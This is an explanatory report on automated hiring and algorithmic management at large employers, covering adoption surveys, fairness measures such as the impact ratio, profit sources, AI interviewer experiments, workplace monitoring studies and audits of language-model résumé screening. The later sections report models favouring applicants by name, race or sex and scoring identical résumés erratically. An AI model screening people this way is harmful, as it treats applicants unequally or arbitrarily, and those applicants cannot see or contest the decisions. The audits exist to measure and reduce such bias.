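# Automated hiring and worker management at large firms: unfair harm to workers and how to weigh it against profit

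## What are automated hiring and worker-management systems, and when is their harm unfair?

Large employers use software both to choose staff and to supervise them. An automated hiring system scores, ranks, interviews or rejects job applicants before a human recruiter looks at them, or in place of one. Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace, monitoring, scheduling, paying or disciplining workers. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term to a 2015 paper on how ride-hailing platforms oversee drivers without employing them in the usual sense. The practice has since spread to conventional employers.

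Neither kind of system has to involve artificial intelligence. Some follow fixed "if-then" rules that a person wrote and an auditor can read. Others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data to make probabilistic predictions, and their decisions are harder to trace. Systems also differ in whether they replace managers or assist them. On ride-hailing platforms, the software runs in real time with hardly any human involvement, while in conventional firms it more often gives managers information or suggestions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also found that most current applications assist managers, but added that they often make work more intense.

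### One applicant, from application to offer

In an invented but typical case, a woman who left work for eight months to care for her father applies to be a claims clerk at a large insurer. Her application goes first into an applicant tracking system, the software that firms use to store and sort applications. Somebody at the insurer has already set the criteria for selecting applications, perhaps a certificate or a minimum number of years' experience, and for rejecting them. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman et al., 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 48% of employers with such filters used them to screen out middle-skill candidates (those without a bachelor's degree) over employment gaps of more than six months. If the insurer is one of them, the software rejects her application and no recruiter opens it.

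Suppose it is not, and she goes on to an automated assessment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vendor, pymetrics, ran this stage for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from those of random profiles in its database. The score therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of people already in the job, which may or may not reflect how well she would do it. Scores run from 0 to 1, with applicants above 0.5 labelled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

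The average position drew 2,404 applications, so the software would recommend roughly 1,400 people to the recruiter, far more than anyone will interview. Humans or further software then make a second, heavier cut. Bommasani and colleagues treat the thousand or so applicants whom the software doesn't recommend as rejected, reasoning that nobody can read applications by hand at this volume. That assumption is probably good for jobs with thousands of applicants. It is weaker for smaller pools, where earlier research that they cite found employers short-listing between 18% and 31% of applicants whom the software had ranked in the bottom half.

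Firms also use algorithms for interviews, testing and some background checks, according to Riso and colleagues. In the pymetrics pipeline the employer still decided whom to interview and whom to hire, but only from among the people the software had let through. People who never saw the claims clerk's application had already made the choices that mattered most to her. They had chosen which filters to switch on, which employees to use as the model's examples, and where to set the cutoff.

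### One worker, through a shift

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists 15 software tools for managing workers in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on its survey of managers. It groups the tools by whether they instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

Before a warehouse picker arrives at work, a scheduling program matches staff to expected orders and proposes his hours, which a manager can still change in many firms. Once he clocks in, the software assigns him an activity and may tell him how to do it, item by item. It can also log his completed tasks, working time, speed and location, and in some firms signs of fatigue. In a call centre, the software would assign customers to workers in the same way and might also analyse the content or tone of their calls. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*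 (2025), a reading of the survey by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, reports that 55% of US firms monitor conversations.

At the end of the shift, the numbers go into targets, leaderboards, rewards and sanctions. A human manager can matter most at this stage. A manager who knows that a blocked aisle delayed a picker by twenty minutes can decline to issue the warning that his speed would otherwise trigger. Outsiders can't easily tell whether managers do this, and a manager who signs every warning the software drafts isn't deciding anything. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work covers systems that only support decisions as well as those that make them. Riso and colleagues note that this helps to stop firms from escaping the rules by involving a human in name only.

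### How common the systems are

The OECD surveyed just over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries in 2024. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one of the 15 tools. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The countries differed even more in how many tools firms used: 76% of US managers reported ten or more, while European firms typically had between three and five.

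European firms were also more selective about which kinds of tools they used. About 69% had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. Automated discipline, the most worrying use, is therefore much rarer than the headline figure might suggest, at least outside the United States.

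The OECD says its broad definition pushes adoption rates up, because a firm with one program for drawing up rotas counts as an adopter. Surveys with different questions have produced very different rates.

| Survey (all 2024) | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD employer survey | 6,047 managers in six countries | Any of 15 tools at the firm | US 90%, four EU countries 79%, Japan 40% |
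| Special Eurobarometer | 26,415 people in the EU | Any of six activities, in a current or previous workplace | 51.3% |
| European Working Conditions Survey | 36,644 workers in 34 European countries | Software that allocates tasks, schedules work or monitors performance | 42.3% of EU workers |
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | Over 41,000 workplaces | Two yes-or-no questions, on allocation and on monitoring | 14.5% of firms |

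The two lower figures can both be right, because one is a share of workers and the other a share of firms. If big employers adopt these systems first, the share of workers affected will be larger than the share of firms. The 42.3% figure is the better guide to how many people in Europe work under these systems, though it ranges from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark.

The 90% figure for hiring is separate from the OECD's, since none of the 15 tools behind the OECD's figure concerns recruitment, and it deserves more suspicion. Bommasani and colleagues state that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Their summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), changes this to ninety percent using "AI screening tools". The number appears to come from *Hidden Workers*, for which Fuller and colleagues surveyed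 2,275 senior leaders in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020, all at firms with at least 50 employees. Axios' *Tech's double-edged sword in the job market* (2021) did attribute the result to all three countries.

Only 63% of the surveyed employers, and 75% of those in the United States, used recruitment management software at all. The 92% to 94% who filtered or ranked candidates with it can therefore only be a share of those users, a condition everyone has dropped. If American users behaved like the rest, about 70% of US firms filtered or ranked candidates this way. That is a large majority, and it has quite possibly grown since 2020. But the estimate leaves out the small firms that make up most employers, and it includes filters as simple as "has a degree", which few people would call AI.

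### Harm and unfair harm

A system harms an applicant or worker if it leaves that person worse off than some alternative would have. Much of this harm is nobody's fault. When 2,404 people apply for a position, any hiring method will disappoint nearly all of them, and a tiring job can be fair. Calling a harm unfair requires a further reason, and the complaints against these systems rest on three such reasons.

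**Unequal treatment of groups.** US law distinguishes two forms of unequal treatment. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. An example is a score cut-off of 0.5 for men and 0.6 for women. Adverse impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule selects one group at a much lower rate than another, even if no one intended it. Lawyers call a claim based on adverse impact a disparate impact claim.

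The impact ratio is a measure of adverse impact. It is one group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass a given stage, divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and that the software passes 600 from group A and 450 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny. Group B would need 480 passes to reach that line and 600 to reach parity. If recruiters then treat everyone who passed alike, the impact ratio for job offers will also be about 0.75.

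Small groups can produce such a ratio by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance, meaning a test statistic of at least 1.96. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the statistic in the example is about 6.7. With 40 in each group, of whom 24 and 18 pass, the ratio is still 0.75 but the statistic is only about 1.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even a significant ratio only starts an inquiry, since it does not show why the groups differ, and an employer may defend the rule as job-related and a business necessity.

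The four-fifths rule's arithmetic remains useful, but its official standing is in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. The commission plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), rescission would leave the statute and private lawsuits under it in place.

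**A decision can be unfair because it is arbitrary and the person cannot contest it.** The six-month filter cannot distinguish a difficult pregnancy from a sick parent or a military spouse's relocation, and applicants usually do not know that it exists. Of the employers using filtering software, 94% told Fuller and colleagues that it removed middle-skill candidates who could do the job, though this includes those who answered "sometimes". The pymetrics games raise a similar worry. The company stored the results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one bad evening could hurt an applicant's chances for most of a year.

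Defenders reasonably reply that a fixed rule is the same for everyone, while a recruiter's mood varies. That consistency answers the charge of caprice, but it doesn't help someone whom the rule fits badly and who has nobody to tell. Appealing to a manager is of little use if the manager doesn't understand the decision either. Among managers in the OECD survey who used algorithmic management, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong.

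Harm can seem unfair when the people harmed get no share of the gain. Suppose a warehouse raises every picker's target by a tenth, publishes the rule and hears appeals, and no group fares worse than another. If the extra output becomes profit while the pickers get sore backs and the same pay, many people would still call it unfair. Higher wages or shorter hours would weaken the complaint. The same reasoning applies to qualified applicants whom a cheap filter rejects, since the employer saves money on recruiters and the applicants get nothing.

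### Compared with what?

All of these complaints depend on a baseline, and people who disagree about the systems often use different baselines without noticing. This example uses the same two groups of 1,000 as before and keeps the total number of people who pass at 1,050. The other rows are invented for illustration.

| Method | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
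| The recruiters it replaced | 650 | 400 | 0.62 |
| A better-designed system | 550 | 500 | 0.91 |
| No screening, places drawn by lot | 525 | 525 | 1.00 |

The software passes 50 more members of group B than the recruiters do, but 50 fewer than the better design and 75 fewer than the lottery. Because the number of places is fixed, each difference is reversed for group A. The lottery has the best ratio, but it ignores whether applicants can do the job.

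The right baseline depends on the decision. A firm wondering whether to go back to human recruiters should compare the software with how those recruiters actually behaved. Judging whether the firm is to blame for the remaining harm requires a comparison with a better-designed system, because a harm that a cheap redesign would remove is hard to excuse. US law has a similar idea, the less discriminatory alternative, which is another selection method that serves the employer's purpose about as well with less adverse impact. Doing better than a biased recruiter does not make 0.75 acceptable if 0.91 was available at the same cost. The comparison with no system at all suits the broadest question, whether applicants or workers as a whole are better off because the technology exists. That question is usually the hardest to answer because few large employers still work without such systems.

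Evidence on algorithmic management often lacks a baseline showing how workers would fare without it. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), from a centre-left European think tank, drew on a survey of more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. Those answers are good evidence that the jobs are hard, but weaker evidence that the software made them so. Firms may well install it first where work was already closely supervised, and a survey of this kind cannot show what the same warehouse was like under a human supervisor.

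## What do firms gain from these systems?

Large firms pay for these systems because they expect them to raise profit. The software can do this in at least six ways, some of which work by making other people worse off.

| Source of profit | What the firm gains | New value, or value moved from someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper screening | Fewer recruiter hours per application | New value, unless applicants put in the hours instead |
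| Better hires | Workers who suit the job | Mostly new value, though a rival may lose the same worker |
| Lower turnover | Less spending on recruiting and training replacements | New value, if people stay because the job suits them |
| More output per hour | More work for the same wage | New value if the software removes wasted steps, moved from workers if they just work harder |
| Less idle time or theft | Fewer paid minutes without work, less missing stock | Mostly moved: workers lose rest, and the firm gets its own goods back |
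| Lower pay | A smaller wage bill | Moved from workers |

More output per hour is the hardest of these gains to classify, because the firm's accounts look the same whether the gain is new value or comes at the worker's expense. Suppose a warehouse picker earns $20 an hour and picks 100 items, each worth 30 cents to the firm after costs other than his wage. The firm keeps $10 an hour. Software then raises his pace to 110 items, and the firm keeps $13. If the software planned shorter walks between shelves, the extra $3 is new value. If he is walking faster, and would have wanted another $2 an hour to agree to that, then $2 of the firm's gain came from him and only $1 is new. If he would have wanted $5, the firm is still $3 better off, but he and the firm together are $2 worse off.

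A wage cut moves money from workers to the firm without producing anything. Monitoring could make such cuts possible. In the efficiency-wage model, firms pay more than workers could get elsewhere partly because they can't watch everyone, so a firm that can watch everyone has less reason to pay extra.

### AI interviewers and the hiring decision

The largest experiment on hiring took place at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for big American and European clients. Of the 70,884 applications from March to June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an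 AI.

A human recruiter made the hiring decision in every group after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having software collect the information and a person judge it. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, no study has established that software can safely make the final employment decision alone.

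| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more people at work a month later. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance in so large a sample.

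The 17% rise in retention came entirely from more applicants starting work, not from workers staying longer. Recruiters made more offers after AI interviews, and more of the people who accepted one turned up and passed the final checks. Of those who started work, 82% in each group were still there after a month (626 of 763 after human interviews, 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's own university, Chicago Booth, misreports this. It gives 6% better retention among people who accepted an offer and started the job, but the paper's 6% covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for lower turnover, and a month is a short test in an industry where up to 60% of US call-centre workers leave each year.

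Recruiters may have made more offers because the AI drew out more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters may also have been more lenient toward interviews they had not conducted themselves. They gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks (2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale), even though these applicants did no better on the reasoning test and slightly worse in English. The later outcomes are evidence against leniency alone, since a lower bar would probably have let in people who quit or failed sooner. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. The AI interviews seem to have led to more hires of about the same quality.

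The value of that gain depends on the employer. PSG's clients always needed more staff, so its recruiters could make an offer to anyone who met their standard. An insurer with ten vacancies and 2,000 applicants will hire ten people whoever does the interviewing. It would gain only if the new method led to better hires or cost less.

The savings on interviewing itself were small. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in a low-wage market at $2.48 and of an AI interview at between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. With their assumed set-up fee of $10,000, the cheapest AI pays for itself after 8,475 interviews and the most expensive never does. At the lowest price, 40,000 interviews would save about $37,000, which is very little for PSG's parent company, Teleperformance, an $11 billion business. Savings are larger in high-wage markets, where a human interview costs $6.37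 and the AI breaks even within 3,000 interviews even at the highest price. These estimates are stylised and leave out any extra time recruiters need to review interviews they did not conduct.

Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the AI made contact sooner, but recruiters took longer to make an offer. The median wait was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though this difference is only marginally significant.

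The firm's gain does not appear to have harmed applicants. They rated the two kinds of interview about equally, apart from finding the AI less natural, and 78% of those with a choice picked the AI. Fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3% against 6.0%), though only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it. However, 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults spoiled another 7% of calls. PSG had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as its chief AI economist after the study ended.

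### Better candidates, and who does the work of finding them

AI interviews may help more where a CV reveals little. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and produces a report rating each of the candidate's skills. In the larger experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior software job. Recruiters reviewed 8,957 of them as usual, using a CV and a keyword-based score. The platform invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview first and gave recruiters the reports. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group, and a hiring manager interviewed them without knowing which group they came from.

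Of the finalists from the AI-assisted route, 54% (19 people) passed, against 34% (12 people) from the ordinary route. With so few people, the standard error of the 20-point difference is about 12 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to over 40 points. When Aka and colleagues shuffled the finalists between the two routes at random, they got a gap at least this big about 15% of the time. The AI-assisted recruiters also had nearly three times as many applicants, which alone added 4.5 points in one simulation.

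The other experiment is better evidence, even though it covered only 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs. All had completed the AI interview, and the only difference was whether the recruiter could read the report. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The gap was 17.5 points, with a standard error of 8.5, and random shuffling produced a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

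The report probably helps because CVs contain false claims. In the larger experiment, about 21% of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An outside developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skill ratings.

In both results, "better" means more likely to impress a hiring manager, because Aka and colleagues have no data on how the people hired performed or how long they stayed. Another reason for caution is that two of the paper's authors hold positions at micro1. Aka and colleagues expect smaller gains for senior or non-technical jobs, where recruiters can already learn more from a CV or track record.

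The experiment also shows that screening can become cheaper for a firm by shifting work to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview would cut recruiters' work on the software job from about 160 hours to 82, saving about $4,300. About 6,400 applicants spent 4,170 hours being interviewed, or about 53 applicant hours for each recruiter hour saved. That is a saving of about $1.03 per applicant hour. If an hour of an applicant's time is worth more than that, as it surely is in most countries, screening became more expensive overall and the firm stopped paying for most of it. Better matches between people and jobs could still make the exchange worthwhile, but nobody has measured their value.

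A long interview can also lose the firm good applicants, which it would miss if it counted only its recruiters' hours. Three-quarters of the invited applicants never completed the interview. Aka and colleagues found that these dropouts were less likely than the others to report a new job five months later, which suggests that many were not looking very hard. But in the Monash University experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), an AI-assessed interview put off the most qualified applicants in particular. At PSG, too, applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores than those who chose a human.

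### Output under monitoring

Employers have monitored workers electronically for decades, but older research found little evidence that this increases output. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, described in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, combined studies of more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance. A 2025 review by the psychologist Cornelius König reached much the same conclusion. He thinks workers may speed up briefly and then get used to being watched.

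Newer experiments help explain why the average is so close to zero. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, hired people in an online labour market and sorted them into high and low performers. They then randomised whether software monitored each worker and whether the worker was given a reason for that decision based on his or her own performance. Monitoring had no significant effect on output on average, but imposing or removing it without such an explanation significantly reduced output.

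Scientific American describes what appears to be the same experiment, on the freelance platform Upwork. The output of top performers fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why, but did not fall when they were told that they had earned this freedom through good work. A sentence of explanation was enough to prevent the drop and costs much less than software, which weakens the argument that the drop shows the software was useful.

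Monitoring can also change what workers produce. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each, with a $1 bonus for every caption ranked in the top 30%. They told about half the workers that a person would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in slightly less time. They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, against 10% for the others, which suggests they used outside tools such as chatbots more often.

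Whether their captions were worse depends on how one values length. The human graders, who liked long captions, gave the AI-judged group slightly higher marks overall, 5.07 against 4.97 out of 9. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both the human graders and ChatGPT gave that group lower marks, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. The loss is modest, and a single session of about 75 minutes cannot show whether it would grow or fade over months in a job.

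Using AI to grade every caption cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. That is about 52 cents a caption for each student and about a third of a cent for the AI. An employer would save money with the AI unless its lower quality cost roughly 50 cents a caption. For routine work, the loss may well be smaller. For a radiologist's notes on an X-ray, which Almog and colleagues mention as a kind of captioning, a small loss of quality could cost far more than the grading.

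Other experiments on AI managers have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that some found higher productivity, especially among workers who expected a human manager to be biased against them. The paper itself found that workers accepted lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation, which is relevant to the last row of the table above. When that happens, the firm gains without producing more, and all of the gain comes from the workers.

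*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in removing monitoring at a big German bakery chain, where staff disliked the checklists they had to fill in. After the researchers surveyed workers and managers, the firm dropped two of the most time-consuming and least useful checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales rose in those stores, far fewer store managers left, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. The result shows that a firm can lose money on monitoring without knowing it. It does not show that most monitoring loses money, because these were the two checklists that people at the firm thought least worthwhile, and checklists are a cruder tool than software that tracks every scan.

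Monitoring can also have benefits that none of these experiments tested. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero by using headbands that track brainwaves, which would be good for the miners as well as the firm. Firms also commonly monitor workers to prevent theft, a benefit that an experiment with online caption-writers cannot measure because they have nothing to steal.

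### Why more output is not the same as more profit

Each of these experiments measures an outcome several steps removed from revenue or costs, and so from profit. To estimate the profit from PSG's eight extra workers per 1,000 applicants, one would need to know what each worker earns for the client, how much training and pay cost, how long the worker stays after the first month, and what the slower reviews cost the recruiters. One would also need to know whose profit to count. PSG, its client and the company that sells the voice agent are separate businesses, and the prices they charge each other determine how they share the gain. If every recruitment firm adopts the same agent, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to clients.

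Measures of the software's own performance are even weaker evidence of profit. In one online test in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a talent-search engine's click-through conversion rate rose by 17.29%. The review treats such results as good evidence that a platform works better as a marketplace, but not that it picks better workers. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, point out a similar gap for AI in general, where large productivity gains on individual tasks need not appear in a firm's overall results.

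No published experiment appears to have measured a firm's profit with and without an automated hiring system or algorithmic management. This is partly because a company has only one profit figure, even if researchers randomly assign 67,000 applications within it, and nobody can see what that figure would have been otherwise. Researchers can avoid this problem in chains of stores or warehouses by treating each site as a separate test. Friebel and colleagues used that design and came closest to measuring profit, but they measured sales, which can rise while profit falls.

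Defenders can reply that firms keep buying the software and seldom keep paying for things that lose them money. Scientific American expects the market for employee monitoring to exceed $4 billion in 2026. This argument is reasonable and probably holds for cheap screening, where a firm can count the recruiter hours it saves. It is weaker for monitoring. König finds that many companies collect data simply because they have the technology, then do not know what to do with it. The German bakery chain kept its two useless checklists until researchers asked the staff about them.

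## Do automated screeners discriminate more than human recruiters?

Human recruiters discriminate too, and economists can measure this by sending real employers pairs of invented résumés with equivalent qualifications. The résumés in each pair differ only in a signal of race, sex or age, usually the name, so a consistent gap in callbacks is evidence of disparate treatment. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004, when they found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than résumés with Black-sounding names.

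### The human baseline

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied the method to big firms. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, with four pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, but they contacted those with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, or about 23 per 100 compared with 25 per 100. The impact ratio is about 0.92, so this discrimination would pass the four-fifths rule, even though US law forbids treating applicants differently by race at any scale.

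The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination, and Kline and colleagues were highly confident that 23 companies discriminated. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so men and women did equally well on average.

These employers were using whatever software they already had, so the results do not measure human judgement alone, but people probably caused most of the racial gap. The gap varied little between the outside companies that run firms' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not drive the differences between firms. It was also much smaller at firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, plausibly because a central recruiting office leaves less to local managers' discretion. Defenders of screening software make the same argument for it.

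### Language models on the same test

Early screening software learned from past hiring decisions, which gave people reason to expect it to be at least as biased as human recruiters. In 2018 Jeffrey Dastin reported that an internal Amazon tool, which the company abandoned, had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now read many résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 of them with a close copy of the experiment that Kline and colleagues had run on employers. Each model played a hiring manager for about 6,000 real entry-level postings. It judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, and for each profile it answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

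OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This is about the same as the published gap among real employers, 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap was larger, but they give the employers' figure as 1.6. Of the 13 newer models, four had no significant gap and nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those nine results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

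The apparent reversal between model generations depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trained the later models to avoid the old bias and overcorrected, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a firm that prefers Black or female applicants because of their names is practising disparate treatment. Firms can avoid much of this discrimination by choosing another model, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or sex.

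The net gap understates how often the name decided the outcome, because pairs that favoured the white name and pairs that favoured the Black name cancel out. Even with a gap of zero, the name could decide thousands of outcomes. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It passed only the white name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443, which produces the 2.12-point gap. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in favour of Black names. It gave different answers within 3,643 pairs (15%), which implies that about 2,180 favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one.

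### What changing only the name can miss

Yes-or-no shortlisting decisions can hide differences in how a model scores applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four openly available models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing known qualifications and having each model judge each résumé 20 times. For a software job, removing three required qualifications cut the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, yet the model still shortlisted every version every time. A test that looks only at shortlisting decisions could therefore easily miss a smaller penalty for an applicant's name, which could matter a lot when only the top few of 2,000 applicants advance.

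Even on the finer scale, Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between surnames from India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual names could still change a score a lot. With two qualifications missing, one model gave the same résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other examples went the opposite way, and Roy and colleagues picked all of them afterwards from many comparisons, so the examples are better evidence of erratic scoring than of discrimination.

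Real résumés also reveal identity through more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording but kept the work history, education and skills the same. They then asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

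Part of that gap came from adjectives. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. When Keita and colleagues used identical wording for both sexes on a subset of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The estimates would harm women only if a firm used them to set its offers.

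Some firms also have models summarise applications for a recruiter. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million four-sentence summaries with four models, pairing each invented résumé with eight names that signalled different races and sexes. The three factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job, sometimes did. For a chief executive's job, one model wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's.

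To see whether such wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two of the four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score applicants from 1 to 10 using only the fourth sentence of the summary. No group consistently scored higher, so an ordinary audit would have passed the system. But with a pass mark of 6, one applicant passed and the other failed in about 9% of the pairs of identical applicants under one model and 10% under the other. When the models scored the whole summary, the figure fell to 4.4% for both, close to the rates when they scored the résumé itself (5.6% and 2.9%).

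Much of this instability has little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply changed the tone of the fourth sentence, running the same name twice also changed it sharply. This is stronger evidence that the decision is arbitrary than that it treats groups unequally, though an arbitrary decision would still matter to the applicant. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions, so a recruiter at the end of the process may not correct the error.

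Test prompts can also be simpler than the ones firms would use. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Karvonen and Marks added realistic context to hiring prompts. With that context, simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. That is about four times the largest racial gap in the simpler test by Gao and colleagues.

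A matched-résumé test cannot detect adverse impact, however realistic its prompt, because it holds constant the traits that a neutral-looking rule acts on. For example, the filter for six-month employment gaps will treat two identical résumés with the names Emily and Lakisha the same way, so the audit will find no discrimination. But if more women than men in the real applicant pool have taken time out to care for someone, the filter will reject more women. Detecting this requires data on actual applicants, as in the study of pymetrics.

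### Whether the software picks the better applicant

Equal treatment is worth less if the software cannot identify the better-qualified applicant. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They generated pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more relevant ones, and asked nine models to pick the stronger applicant or declare a tie. With one extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 55%. With three, most models chose correctly more than 95% of the time.

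For the median model, 93% of the errors were false ties, where the model called a tie although one applicant was stronger, and 7% were choices of the weaker applicant. A false tie does little harm if a person then looks at both résumés, but many screening systems have to produce a ranking and cannot declare a tie. These results also somewhat overstate how accurate the models are in practice, since accuracy fell by nine points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés that people had posted online.

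Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of applicants with equal qualifications but different signals of race or sex. The right answer was a tie, but most models picked a winner more than 10% of the time. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5 chose almost evenly and the pattern weakened or reversed for one job that required German. When one applicant was better qualified, the models overrated each group at similar rates. The bias therefore seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker. It could still affect many people, because a pool of thousands will have many near-equal applicants around any cutoff.

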